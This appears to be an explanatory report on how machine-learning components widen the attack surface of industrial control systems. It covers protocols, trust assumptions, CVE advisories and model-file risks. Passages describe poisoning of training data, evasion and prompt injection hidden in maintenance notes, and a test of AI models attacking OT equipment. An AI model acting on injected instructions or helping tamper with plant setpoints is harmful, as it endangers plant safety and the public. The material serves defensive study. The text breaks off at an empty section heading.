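# How AI components widen the attack surface of industrial control systems

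## Industrial control systems and where machine learning sits in them

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator stations that runs an industrial process, such as oil refining, water treatment or power generation. ICSs are the main kind of operational technology (OT), the broader category of computers and networks that monitor or change physical processes. Machine learning models, which derive their behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, now monitor these systems for faults, advise operators and, in some plants, set the valves. Each model needs input data, a computer to run on and a route for its output, and an attacker can try to exploit any of these.

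### One loop: a tank and its valve

Take a water tank three metres high. Water leaves at the bottom as customers draw it and enters at the top through a motorised valve. The operator wants the level to stay at two metres, and that target is the setpoint. A sensor measures the level and sends the figure to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed cycle. An actuator is whatever moves the process; here it is the valve. On every cycle the PLC compares the measured level with the setpoint and adjusts the valve. In the simplest version the rule is

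valve opening = u₀ + K × (setpoint − measured level)

where u₀ is the opening that balances normal demand and K fixes how strongly the PLC reacts to an error. With u₀ at 40% and K at 50 percentage points per metre, a reading of 1.8 metres opens the valve to 50%, and a reading of 2.2 metres closes it to 30%. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. Industrial PLCs usually add two more terms, one for how long the error has lasted and one for how fast it is changing.

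The PLC can do all this unattended, but operators still need to be able to monitor it. They can monitor and command many controllers at once through two kinds of supervisory system. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) covers a wide area, while a distributed control system (DCS) covers a single plant. A tank that is one of forty scattered across a county belongs to a SCADA system, and one inside a chemical works is supervised by a DCS. The *Guide to Operational Technology Security*, published in 2023 by the US standards institute NIST, describes both. In its SCADA example, a control centre polls the field sites at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints when needed. The operator screen shows the level and lets the operator change the setpoint. A database called the historian stores the plant's past measurements, including every level reading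 and valve position, and is the usual source of training data.

When the process crosses a limit, a safety instrumented system (SIS) brings it to a safe state. On this tank, the SIS consists of a float switch at 2.7 metres, a small logic unit and a second valve on the inlet pipe. When the water lifts the float, the second valve shuts, whatever the PLC is doing. Engineers traditionally kept such systems physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system, but NIST notes that some modern ones exchange data with it.

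### Why a plant is not an office

Managers of office IT worry first about who can read or change their data. In OT, the safety of people comes first and the protection of the process second, so NIST states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

Many ordinary security practices are hard to apply to industrial control systems. Restarting a frozen office server interrupts work for a few minutes, but restarting the tank's PLC leaves the valve without a controller while customers go on drawing water, so plants schedule outages days or weeks ahead. They install patches during those outages, but first the vendor and the plant must both test the update, and the plant may have to revalidate the whole system. Some equipment runs on operating systems that their makers no longer patch.

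The equipment also stays in place for a long time. NIST puts the life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, against three to five years for office machines. Old controllers may lack encryption, error logging or even password protection, and may not have the memory for anyone to add them. Some vendors withdraw support from a plant that installs another company's security software without their approval. Timing is strict too: control loops run on cycles that range from milliseconds to minutes, and a delay that no office worker would notice can upset a fast loop. (A revision of the guide began with NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).)

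Machine-learning software is usually updated frequently, and often automatically, but once it is inside the plant its updates may have to wait for the next shutdown, like those for everything else. The model also needs upkeep that the PLC does not, because a model trained on last year's demand may be wrong by next year, and the size of its error is much harder to predict than that of the simple formula above. The formula also misses its target when demand changes, but an engineer can calculate the error beforehand. If demand doubled, the valve would have to stand at 80%, and the level would settle at 1.2 metres.

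### The Purdue levels and the AI at each

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which ranks them from field devices at Level 0 to business networks at Levels 4 and 5. Levels 0 to 3 make up the control layer, and the levels above them make up the enterprise layer. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, lists typical AI uses at each level. The table follows that list and adds what each use's output can do.

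| Level | What sits there | AI uses | What the output does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, valve | Source of the data that models learn from and check | Nothing by itself |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state | Advises or acts |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA or DCS, operator screen | Quality control: early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator | Advises |
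| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, production management software | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators | Advises |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant and office data together, including threat detection | Mostly reads; some tools can act |

The lower levels mostly have predictive models: small programs that take in measurements and put out a number or a category. Language models, which take in text and produce text, sit mostly at the top, often working on data that the plant has exported. Timing is one reason. Another is that developers usually build some randomness into a language model, so that the same question need not get the same answer twice, which is a poor property in anything that moves a valve. An assistant that answers a technician's questions from manuals and maintenance records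 can live with both limits. An agent is a language model that can also call tools and so act on other systems. (CISA uses the word more widely, for software built on other kinds of model as well.)

For security, what a model's output can change matters at least as much as the level it occupies. Some models only turn plant data into reports, such as a weekly estimate of demand on the tank, and send nothing back to the plant. Others produce advice, such as a warning to an operator that the valve is starting to stick or a recommendation to a planner to replace it before winter. A common kind at the lower levels is the learned monitor, which is trained on normal plant data and raises an alarm when new data do not fit. Models that change a setpoint or an actuator with no person in between are learned controllers. The examples in OECD's *AI in manufacturing* include software that adjusts injection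 pressure to cut rejects and systems that stop heavy machinery when they detect a person nearby. Learned controllers have already run process units at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia and at an ENEOS chemical plant in Japan.

An AI component that only advises operators can still influence the process. If an operator accepts every recommendation, the AI in effect chooses the setpoint. Operators may also take the absence of an alarm from an AI monitor to mean that all is well. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skill of running the equipment by hand.

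A plant can also acquire these models unintentionally. According to CISA, some OT devices now come with AI built in, and some of those may need an internet connection to work.

### How widespread it is

The figures on industrial AI adoption are weak. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) draws on more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries, and its published results cover firms with revenues above $100 million. Of these, 20% described their use of AI in industrial operations as mature and scaled, 41% as broad deployment across several sites, 25% as early deployment and 14% as exploring or piloting. Cisco adds the first two and reports that 61% are deploying AI at scale. But the four answers sum to 100%, with no category for firms that use no AI, so the survey describes only adopters. Cisco also has a commercial interest in adoption because it sells the networks that adopters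 need.

Broader counts are much lower. According to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), about 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. That covers every sector and any kind of AI, including a sales-office chatbot. The OECD calls adoption in manufacturing "modest and highly fragmented", with pharmaceuticals and electronics ahead and food processing, textiles and basic metals behind. The OECD's description probably fits the ordinary European factory better, and Cisco's numbers probably fit large firms that have already started using AI. None of these figures shows how many models are in the control layer, or how many of those can operate physical equipment such as valves.

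Cisco's survey gives some idea of where industrial AI is heading. Automated quality inspection was listed by 41% of firms in early deployment and 70% of those with mature deployments, and predictive maintenance by 37% and 55%, though the question combined uses that firms were exploring with uses they had deployed. Because of AI, 51% of respondents expected their industrial networks to need more reliable connectivity, and 40% expected them to need more wireless and mobile connections.

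### Counting the ways in

More connections mean more places to attack, and there is an exact way to say so. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, start from a system and its environment. The environment has three parts: a user, whom they treat as the adversary; a store of data; and all the other systems around. The attack surface of the system is then a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

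- M is the set of entry and exit points, the routines through which data enter or leave. A direct point exchanges data with the environment itself. An indirect one gets its data from, or passes them to, another such point inside the system.
- C is the set of channels, the means by which anything outside connects to the system, such as a network socket.
- I is the set of untrusted data items: files, database records and other lasting data that both the system and the adversary can reach.

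System A has a larger attack surface than system B if each of A's three sets contains everything in B's corresponding set and at least one of them contains something more. Manadhata and Wing define a potential attack as any sequence of events in which the system takes in data from its environment or sends data out. They prove that, other things being equal, the set of potential attacks on A strictly contains the set of potential attacks on B. This follows because every sequence possible in B is also possible in A, and A's extra entry point allows at least one sequence that B could not produce. The same argument covers an extra channel, because every channel serves some entry or exit point that cannot run without it.

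Now apply this to the tank. The system is the PLC, the SCADA server and the historian software. The SIS stays out of the count because nothing connects it to the rest. Suppose the plant adds a model that predicts when the valve will stick. It runs on a new server beside the historian, compares past valve commands with the way the level responded, and puts a warning on the operator screen. From time to time the vendor logs in, collects a fresh training set and leaves an updated model file. Counting whole interfaces, and only direct entry and exit points, gives this:

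| Part of the surface | Before | Added with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | PLC reads the level; PLC loads its program; SCADA server accepts a setpoint; historian accepts queries from the office (4) | Model server reads the historian's records, loads the model file and accepts vendor logins (3) |
| Exit points | PLC moves the valve; SCADA server draws the operator screen; historian stores measurements (3) | Model server writes the training set (1) |
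| Channels | Sensor wiring; valve wiring; plant network; operator console; link to the office network (5) | Vendor's remote connection (1) |
| Untrusted data items | PLC program file; historian records (2) | Training set; model file (2) |
| Total | 14 | 7 |

The attack surface has grown from 14 items to 21. The exact numbers mean little, since an engineer who counted individual software routines would get far larger ones. However the items are counted, the plant added some and removed none, so the theorem applies. It still applies if the plant refuses the vendor a remote connection and trains the model on site, because that eliminates only the login and the channel, leaving five of the seven additions.

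In the original plant, the historian's records only flowed outwards, and a false record could mislead whoever wrote the monthly report. Now the model reads those records and an operator acts on its output, so a false record can also affect how the plant is run.

The 21 items do not matter equally, so Manadhata and Wing weigh each one by the damage an attacker could do with it relative to the effort of gaining access to it. For a routine, they estimate the damage from the privileges it runs with. Suppose the plant later lets a model on the same server write the setpoint itself. The new command travels inside the system, so the number of outward-facing items stays at 21. But anyone who can alter the model file or the records it reads can now move water, whereas before they could only mislead a person.

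Manadhata and Wing state that the size of an attack surface indicates how easily an attacker could exploit whatever flaws the software has, and how much harm would follow. A larger surface does not mean that the software has more flaws, and the measure leaves out the attacker's skill and resources.

### Inherited and new risk

The seven additions carry two kinds of risk. An inherited risk is a weakness that the AI component shares with ordinary software or that the plant already had. The vendor's login and remote connection are examples, because they would be just as dangerous on a server that ran a spreadsheet. A new risk exists because the component learned its behaviour from data or follows instructions in natural language. CISA makes much the same distinction when it says that AI systems face AI-specific risks in addition to traditional cybersecurity risks. As a rough test, a weakness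 is inherited if it would remain after an engineer replaced the model with a fixed rule.

Some AI components bring both old and new security problems. Hostile code in a model file is an old problem in a new format, but a model file can also run perfectly and still have learned the wrong thing, which is a new problem. Training data has long been worth protecting because, as CISA points out, an attacker who obtains a plant's centralised data can plan a more precise attack on the process. A model trained on that data can also retain, in statistical form, readings that the plant would otherwise soon discard, even after the original files are deleted.

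Four terms cover most of what machine learning adds to the attack surface. The first is evasion, which means altering a model's inputs while it is in use so that it gives a wrong output. For example, an attacker might adjust level readings on their way to the model so that a sticking valve looks healthy. False readings can also fool a fixed rule, such as an alarm at 2.5 metres, but a trained model's decision boundary is harder to inspect than that single number because nobody wrote it down.

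Poisoning means altering the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. If the historian holds months of false records when the vendor retrains the model, the next version may treat a sticking valve as normal and keep doing so after the attacker has left.

Drift is the loss of accuracy as the plant moves away from the conditions in the training data, for instance when a new housing estate doubles the demand on the tank. It doesn't require an attacker, but it belongs with the others because it makes them harder to notice. A model that has drifted raises false alarms, and operators get used to dismissing them, so a warning about real interference looks like another false alarm.

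Prompt injection affects only language models and works through instructions hidden in content that the model reads and then follows. Suppose an assistant summarises the tank's maintenance notes, and one note contains a sentence meant for the assistant rather than the technician. The assistant may treat that sentence as a request from its user. Stricter formatting rules for the maintenance database would not help much, because the note is a valid entry.

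## What existing plant architectures take on trust

When the SCADA server sends the tank's PLC a new setpoint, the PLC applies it without checking who sent it or whether the change makes sense. Much of a plant works this way because its designers decided long ago which devices, readings and people the equipment could rely on, and left out the checks. Six of these assumptions matter here. Each had a sound engineering reason, but an AI component makes all six less reliable, some much more than others.

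### A device on the control network may give commands

Modbus is one of the oldest industrial protocols and still one of the most common. A Modbus request that changes a value contains the address of the target device, a code for the operation, the number of a memory register and the value to put there. Nothing in it proves who sent it. If the register holds the tank's setpoint, any computer that can reach the PLC over the network can change the setpoint. DNP3, which electricity and water utilities use to reach remote sites, originally had no authentication either.

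SCADA networks were designed for isolated environments, as Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*. Anyone who could send a message was already inside the plant, so messages were not authenticated. Early controllers also had little computing power to spare, and in an emergency a forgotten password could do more harm than an intruder. Plants later connected these networks to others without adding authentication.

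The best-known evidence of the result is OT:ICEFALL, a set of findings that the security company Forescout began publishing in 2022. CISA (2022) counted 56 vulnerabilities in the first release, and Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* page now lists 61, in devices from 13 vendors. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) describe the work in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, which covers 45 product families from ten vendors. They read the manuals, captured network traffic and reverse-engineered the software that processes it, and a second person checked every finding. Every product had at least one trivial vulnerability. None of the systems cryptographically signed its control logic, so a controller could not distinguish the engineer's program from anyone else's. Some products had authentication, but only in the client software, so an attacker could bypass it.

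Forescout sells monitoring for this kind of equipment and chose products that were common among its customers, so the 45 products are not a random sample. More than ten of the findings also remained in dispute with vendors. Ron Fabela, another OT security specialist, told SiliconANGLE (2022) that the industry already knew about these flaws, and that they were engineering choices "never really meant to be CVEs", meaning entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. He may well be right that they don't belong in the catalogue, but if they were engineering choices, the equipment was deliberately designed to rely on trust.

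According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, and plants often switch off the secure options in newer protocols to make integration easier or to keep old equipment working. Secure versions of Modbus and DNP3 have existed since the early 2000s. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors to learn why so few use them, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports their reasons. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Certain protection messages on electrical networks must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that an old device would take too long to compute a signature. They also worried that an expired certificate would make equipment discard a safety message.

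If the plant lets its sticking-valve model read the PLC directly, an intruder on the model's server may be able to write to the PLC, even though the vendor's software is only advisory. The model only needs to read, but on an unauthenticated network, a computer that can read a register can usually write to one too.

Signed messages would solve only part of this problem. A signature proves which machine sent a command and that nobody altered it on the way, but if a model has learned the wrong thing, its server will still put a valid signature on the bad setpoint.

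### Commands come from known stations, and data flow upward

Control traffic is repetitive. The same server polls the same PLCs all day and occasionally sends a command, so engineers can draw boundaries around it. IEC 62443, the main family of standards for industrial security, calls a group of equipment with similar security needs a zone, and a controlled route between zones a conduit. The tank's PLC and SCADA server might share a zone, with a single conduit carrying historian data towards the office. The control and office networks are usually separated by a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network where each side can leave data for the other without a direct connection.

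In this scheme data mostly travel outwards. In 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which recommends that the plant open every connection from the inside. It also recommends that the plant copy its historian to a second one in the DMZ and that office systems query only the copy. CISA likewise describes OT traffic as mainly one-way.

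The arrangement suits reporting. It also depends on identifying the stations that may send commands, and Wetzels and colleagues found products that identified them only by network address, which another machine can spoof. AI adds a different problem, because a model that improves the process is of little use until its output gets back to the plant.

### The return path

Suppose the water company uses a model in its office cloud to choose the tank's setpoint every hour from demand, weather and electricity prices. The result could reach the valve like this:

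1. The PLC reports the level to the historian, which sends a copy to the DMZ.
2. The model queries the copy and combines it with weather and price data from outside the company.
3. The model places its answer, say 1.7 metres, on a server in the DMZ.
4. A gateway in the control layer connects outwards to that server and collects the number.
5. The SCADA server sends the number to the PLC as an ordinary setpoint change.

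None of these steps breaks a firewall rule. The gateway opened its connection from the inside, as the NCSC advises, and a firewall that tracks connections will admit the reply to a permitted request without a separate rule. The PLC gets its command from the usual server. Yet a less trusted zone now influences a more trusted one, because anyone who can alter the weather feed, the model or the office computer it runs on can affect the water level.

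Boundary equipment can check addresses and ports, and some firewalls also inspect message content and distinguish read commands from write commands. The plant can also require every value to fit an expected format and range. If the plant allows setpoints from 0.5 to 2.6 metres, someone who has tampered with the model can make it return 0.8 metres, which passes these checks. With this tank's control formula, the PLC then closes the inlet completely until the water has dropped to 1.6 metres, reopens it gradually and settles the level at 0.8 metres. The tank now holds 60% less water than the operator intended, which may matter if a pump fails or a large fire breaks out. The safety system does not respond, because its float switch guards only against overflow.

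A model's result can also reach the plant without crossing the control network. The sticking-valve model might open a work order for a healthy valve in the maintenance system, and a technician would then take that valve out of service. CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, describe a similar case in their guidance on AI in OT. Their example is a model that predicts generator failures, and they give premature replacement as the risk. An attacker might well prefer the opposite error, where the model reports nothing while the valve seizes.

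When an AI component gives advice, the operator reads "recommended level: 1.7 metres" and types it in, so the SCADA log records the operator as the source of the change. Equipment that physically allows data to travel only outwards would not block either route, because a person carries the result back in.

The process industry has a formal design for the return path. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in that industry, first described an architecture that gives outside applications read-only access to plant data. A later recommendation, NE 178, adds a "Verification of Request" for the other direction. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* explains that NE 178 sets out how recommendations from outside optimisation systems can reach core control in a highly automated way without endangering the plant. This check is much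 better than letting the model write to the PLC directly, but it can compare a request only with conditions that engineers have written down, and 0.8 metres may satisfy all of them.

The NCSC is stricter and says that monitoring, analytics and business systems should only observe and analyse, with no direct control over OT. An operator who wants hourly setpoints from the cloud can't fully follow that advice.

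*Toward Realistic Privacy Risk in FL-Enabled OT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Imperatrice and Romano, 2026) describes federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without pooling their raw data. In the paper's design, devices such as smart inverters at Level 1 train on local measurements and send model updates to a server in the DMZ, which merges them and sends the merged model back to every device. Firewalls can log that an exchange took place but cannot interpret what the numbers encode.

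Imperatrice and Romano focus on what leaks from the devices to the shared model, such as production cycles or maintenance conditions, and their experiments to measure it are still under way. The model versions sent back to the devices deserve as much attention, because when the shared model is an intrusion detector, a new version can change what every device flags as an intrusion.

### A reading within range is true

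Many level sensors send a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, where 4 means empty and 20 means full. A broken wire gives zero, which the PLC can detect as a fault. Range checks like this are simple and catch common failures, so engineers put them in controllers, alarms and the rules at network boundaries. They don't catch a sensor that reports 2.0 metres when the water is at 2.3. To catch that kind of error, plants have relied on calibration, a second instrument or an operator who knows how the tank normally behaves.

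A model may combine dozens of readings, and several errors that are each too small to trigger an alarm can together change its output. Using a model also removes some informal checking, because nobody looks at each reading before the model uses it.

A plant may also use a model to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure, such as how much chlorine remains at the far end of a pipe, and store the estimate in the historian beside real measurements. Unless someone labels the estimate, the next program to use that record will treat it as a measurement. Language models can also invent data that are plausible but false, as CISA and ASD's ACSC warn, and a range check will not catch plausible values.

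### A tested component keeps behaving as tested

In many plants, controllers run for years almost unchanged. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, gives the example of one that has run a packaging line for fifteen years and restarts once a year, during a planned outage. He calls deterministic behaviour a safety property in itself. Acceptance tests, change control and product certification all depend on a component continuing to behave as it did when it passed its tests.

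Security certification tests were never as strong as the certificates suggest. Of the products that Wetzels and colleagues examined, 74% had a security certification. One explanation they give for flaws in certified products is that certifiers often confirm that a security feature exists without trying to defeat it. Still, the result of even a weak test continues to apply as long as the program doesn't change.

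Testing covers less of a model's behavior to begin with. The tank formula has one changing input, so an engineer could learn nearly everything about it by testing ten well-chosen water levels. A model with ten inputs, each tested at ten levels, has ten billion combinations, and nobody tests them all.

The result also becomes outdated sooner because of drift. Retraining corrects for drift but changes the model's behaviour, while the software around it may keep the same version number. When a vendor hosts the model in its cloud, the behaviour can change without anyone at the plant doing anything.

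CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control, and to keep validating the model after installation rather than test it only once. They also caution that AI systems may not meet OT safety standards, and that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems.

### Failures are random and independent

Safety engineering relies heavily on safeguards failing independently. If the tank's level sensor and its float switch wear out for unrelated reasons, they will rarely fail in the same week. A protection layer is one of several safeguards between a fault and an accident, and engineers give each layer full credit only if it does not fail together with the others. Plants duplicate important sensors and keep the safety instrumented system (SIS) separate for this reason. An attacker can break the assumption of independence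 by disabling two safeguards at the same time.

AI can undermine independence with no attacker present. Suppose a learned controller runs the tank and a learned monitor watches it, and the vendor trained both on the same historian. If those records contain no burst main, a burst main may lead the controller to make a bad decision and the monitor to miss it. The plant has two safeguards on paper and something closer to one in practice. (A later section works out what that costs.)

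The dependence can also extend across sites. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes a platform for indoor farms whose cloud service gathers data from more than 30 facilities. The service deploys controller settings and anomaly baselines learned at one facility to others, where the local control networks run Modbus and BACnet without authentication. Bad settings from one farm could therefore spread to many. If the anomaly baseline came from the same farm, the resulting conditions would count as normal.

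The NCSC tells plants to ask whether the failure of a business system could shut down a physical process. For the water company that gets hourly setpoints from the office cloud, the answer depends on what the PLC does when a new setpoint doesn't arrive. It can reasonably hold the last setpoint for an hour, but that may be a poor fallback if the outage lasts a week.

### The engineer's workstation sends what the engineer intends

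Plants use an engineering workstation to reprogram PLCs. The NCSC says a plant should trust the device used for administration at least as much as the system it manages. Many controllers accept whatever program they receive. A physical switch that separates running from programming offers some defence, but Wetzels and colleagues found distinct modes on only 17% of devices. Even on those devices, an attacker could send an unsigned program while the switch was set to programming for maintenance.

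Ghanem observes that an engineer and an attacker may use identical tools to download new logic. The two differ in timing, authorisation, sequence and context, so a defender has to check those.

An engineer with a coding assistant on the workstation might ask it to make the tank fill more slowly at night, skim the two hundred lines it produces, and download them to the controller during the approved maintenance window. Every check designed to expose an intruder would pass, because the machine is clean, the engineer has permission and the timing is right. The program may still do something the engineer didn't intend. If the assistant also reads documents that outsiders can edit, an outsider could use prompt injection to influence the program.

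CISA and ASD's ACSC expect vendors to sell more devices with AI that can help engineer and modify control. They recommend identifying AI systems in logs separately from users and ordinary machines. Without a separate identity for the AI, the record of the night-time change would show only the engineer's name.

### How much had gone before AI arrived

Most of this trust was arguably misplaced years ago. Historians already connected control networks to office networks, vendors already logged in from outside, and companies already sent plant data to the cloud for analysis. CISA and ASD's ACSC acknowledge that industry has used machine learning and statistical modelling for many years. Plants are also exposed in ways that do not require an AI model. When Wetzels and colleagues searched the public internet for the vulnerable products in their study, they found 2,924 devices from Honeywell's Saia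 Burgess line and 1,305 from Omron. CISA describes how intruders can cross from an office network into a plant through shared login systems.

The objection is largely right about trust in the network, in known stations and in the engineer's workstation. An AI server is one more machine on a network that already trusted too many, and removing it would not make Modbus any safer. The objection is weaker for the other three assumptions. A new housing estate nearby does not make a historian less accurate. Thirty copies of a historian can share a software flaw, but they will not all misjudge the same unfamiliar situation, because they make no judgements about the process.

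The connection back to the plant matters more than the presence of AI. *From Video to Digital Twin* (Mohapatra, 2026) builds a cloud twin, a live computer model of a site, for a food warehouse. The twin displays simulated temperatures, including those of a freezer with a setpoint of −18 °C. If someone tampers with a twin that only displays data, it may mislead people by showing −18 °C while the freezer warms up, but it cannot change the setpoint, and a worker with a thermometer can discover the error. A twin that sends commands back is part of the control system, so tampering with it can cause the freezer to warm up.

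An intruder could also misuse an office spreadsheet that writes setpoints back to the plant, but the gateway can tightly restrict what the spreadsheet sends. If it raises a freezer's setpoint by two degrees whenever electricity is expensive, an engineer can read the rule and see that it should only ever send −18 or −16 °C, so the gateway can block everything else. A learned optimiser is useful because it produces values that nobody listed beforehand. The gateway therefore has to admit a whole range, and anyone who can alter the training data gains another way to move the setpoint within it.

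## Ordinary software flaws that arrive with an AI component

The model that predicts when the tank's valve will stick is only a file, so other software has to collect the readings, run the calculation and deliver the warning. Developers wrote most of that software for websites and data centres, where it has a long history of flaws. The table lists the parts of a typical deployment, though a small product may combine several of them in one device.

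| Part | What it does | Access it needs | Kind of flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Reads levels and valve positions | Connections to PLCs, the SCADA server or the historian | Open sessions to many devices, which an intruder can take over |
| In-memory database or message broker | Holds the latest readings and passes them between programs | Network connections to the collector and the model | Access for anyone on the network |
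| Container runtime | Runs each program in its own compartment | Control over every program on the machine | Missing login checks; operating-system flaws that break the compartments |
| Inference server | Loads the model and answers requests for predictions | The model files and an open network port | Requests that let an outsider run code |
| Model file | Stores what the model learned | Whatever the program that loads it can reach | Hidden code that runs on loading |
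| Update channel | Delivers new software and new models | Permission to install software | Malicious packages under trusted names |
| Vendor cloud link | Sends data out for training and lets the vendor give support | An internet connection, sometimes with a remote login | Devices that face the internet and also reach the plant |

The collector is often the best-connected part of an AI component. A model that monitors forty tanks needs readings from forty PLCs, so its collector may hold a connection to all of them. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test plant where the US consultancy Booz Allen tested how well AI models could attack industrial equipment. One SCADA gateway there held live, logged-in sessions to fourteen devices, including every PLC the attacking model had identified, so access to the gateway gave access to all fourteen.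 The gateway was ordinary SCADA equipment, but an AI data collector with the same connections would expose just as many devices to an intruder.

A collector that polls every PLC all day also makes an attacker's polling program harder to notice. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory from the US National Security Agency and four other agencies, describes attackers who disguise hostile scripts as legitimate monitoring tools.

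### An open database next to the controller

Rockwell Automation's LogixAI lets engineers run predictive models directly within the company's Logix controllers. *FactoryTalk® Analytics™ LogixAI® Exposed Redis DB* (Rockwell Automation, September 2025) disclosed that versions 3.00 and 3.01 contained a Redis database with overly permissive access. Redis is a common open-source program that keeps data in memory so that other programs can exchange it quickly. Someone on the internal network could read and potentially alter sensitive data in the database.

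Rockwell found the flaw, CVE-2025-9364, in its own routine testing and fixed it in version 3.02. It listed no workaround for plants that could not upgrade and referred them to its general security advice. The flaw was not on the official list of exploited flaws, and CISA's *Rockwell Automation Analytics LogixAI* (2025) reported no known public exploitation.

The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard severity scale. According to the ratings that CISA published, an attacker has to be on an adjacent network but needs no login, no unusual conditions and no mistake by a user. The possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability is high in each case. CVSS assigns a number to each rating and combines them:

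impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.84

score = 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8

Each "high" rating contributes the 0.56, and the "adjacent network" rating contributes the 0.62. If anyone on the internet could reach the database, the 0.62 would become 0.85 and the score would be 9.8. The score is therefore only one point lower because the attacker must first get onto the plant's network.

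CISA's summary of the risk mentions only access to sensitive information, although the ratings put tampering and disruption just as high. Neither advisory explains what the database held or whether changing it would alter what the controller did. In many AI deployments, such a database holds the latest readings and the model's most recent results. If the one used by the tank's model did too, someone with write access could change "valve sticking" to "valve healthy" without touching the model.

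### Edge platforms and borrowed libraries

Advisories for other industrial products describe similar flaws, though some of the products are less closely connected to AI. ABB's Edgenius is an edge platform, a computer near the machines that runs applications on plant data. Administrators install and configure those applications through a web portal. ABB discovered that the portal did not properly check whether requests came from logged-in users. According to CISA's *ABB Edgenius Management Portal* (2025), which republishes ABB's text, an attacker on the network could install and run any code, remove applications or change their settings. ABB fixed the flaw in version 3.2.2.0, told customers to disable the portal until they had upgraded, and had no reports of exploitation.

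If a plant runs a model on a platform with this flaw, an intruder can remove or replace the model, although the advisory doesn't call Edgenius an AI product. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2025) adds that the device is attractive to attackers because it connects the internal network to the cloud.

The Belgian notice gives the Edgenius flaw 9.4 on CVSS 4.0, against 8.7 for LogixAI. The ratings differ only on whether the harm could spread to other systems, which was rated "high" for Edgenius and "none" for LogixAI. "None" is a surprisingly mild assumption about software that runs within a controller. It may be correct for this database, but a plant manager who compares only the scores would not know it had been made.

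Siemens sells a comparable platform called Industrial Edge. In January 2026 Chemical Facility Security News (2026) listed authorisation flaws in both its devices and the kit for building them. The access check relied on an identifier that the user supplied, so a user could bypass the check by supplying a different one. In October CERT@VDE (2026) listed further flaws in the kit, which could give a logged-in attacker access to sensitive internal information.

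Platforms of this kind commonly run applications in separate containers, each holding one program and the libraries it needs. The containers on a machine normally share one operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can undermine them all. 1898 & Co.'s *ABB Ability Edgenius* reports that Edgenius was affected by "Copy Fail", a 2026 Linux kernel flaw that lets someone with limited access to a machine gain greater privileges. Customers needed a fix from ABB even though ABB did not write the faulty code.

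Mitsubishi Electric's MELSOFT MaiLab, a data-science tool for improving manufacturing, also had a flaw that came from a library. CISA's *Mitsubishi Electric MELSOFT MaiLab* reports that a remote attacker could use the flaw, which scored 8.2 for severity, to put the tool out of service. CyberMaterial's *Mitsubishi MELSOFT MaiLab Vulnerability* (2024) traces it to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and specifically to the code that checks whether a message has been altered.

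### Model files that run code

Some model file formats contain instructions as well as data. Python programmers often save models with pickle, the language's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call almost any function available to the program. Loading the file therefore runs whatever code its author put there, with the privileges of the program that loads it, before the model makes any predictions.

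*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that more than 100 malicious models turned up in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. Users were still encountering new ones a year later, despite added protections. Keras, a popular machine-learning library, had a related weakness because its model files could include small custom functions stored as executable code. Newer versions have a safe mode, but for compatibility they still load files from older versions in the old way, so an attacker can supply an old-format file. Industrial plants are likely to need that compatibility for longer than most users, since a model trained in 2022 may still be running in 2032.

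Smith and Ingram recommend that organisations check a model's digital signature, scan it for hostile code, load it first on an isolated machine and make sure safe loading is switched on. They also blame the problem partly on a shortage of other formats. That is less true of language models now, because many developers use safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and labels, but the small predictive models found in plants are often still saved as pickle files.

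A signature or a scan would not reveal poisoning. Vendors also compress models to fit small devices. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this compression triggered the bad behaviour, which a plant would miss if it tested only the original file.

### Inference servers

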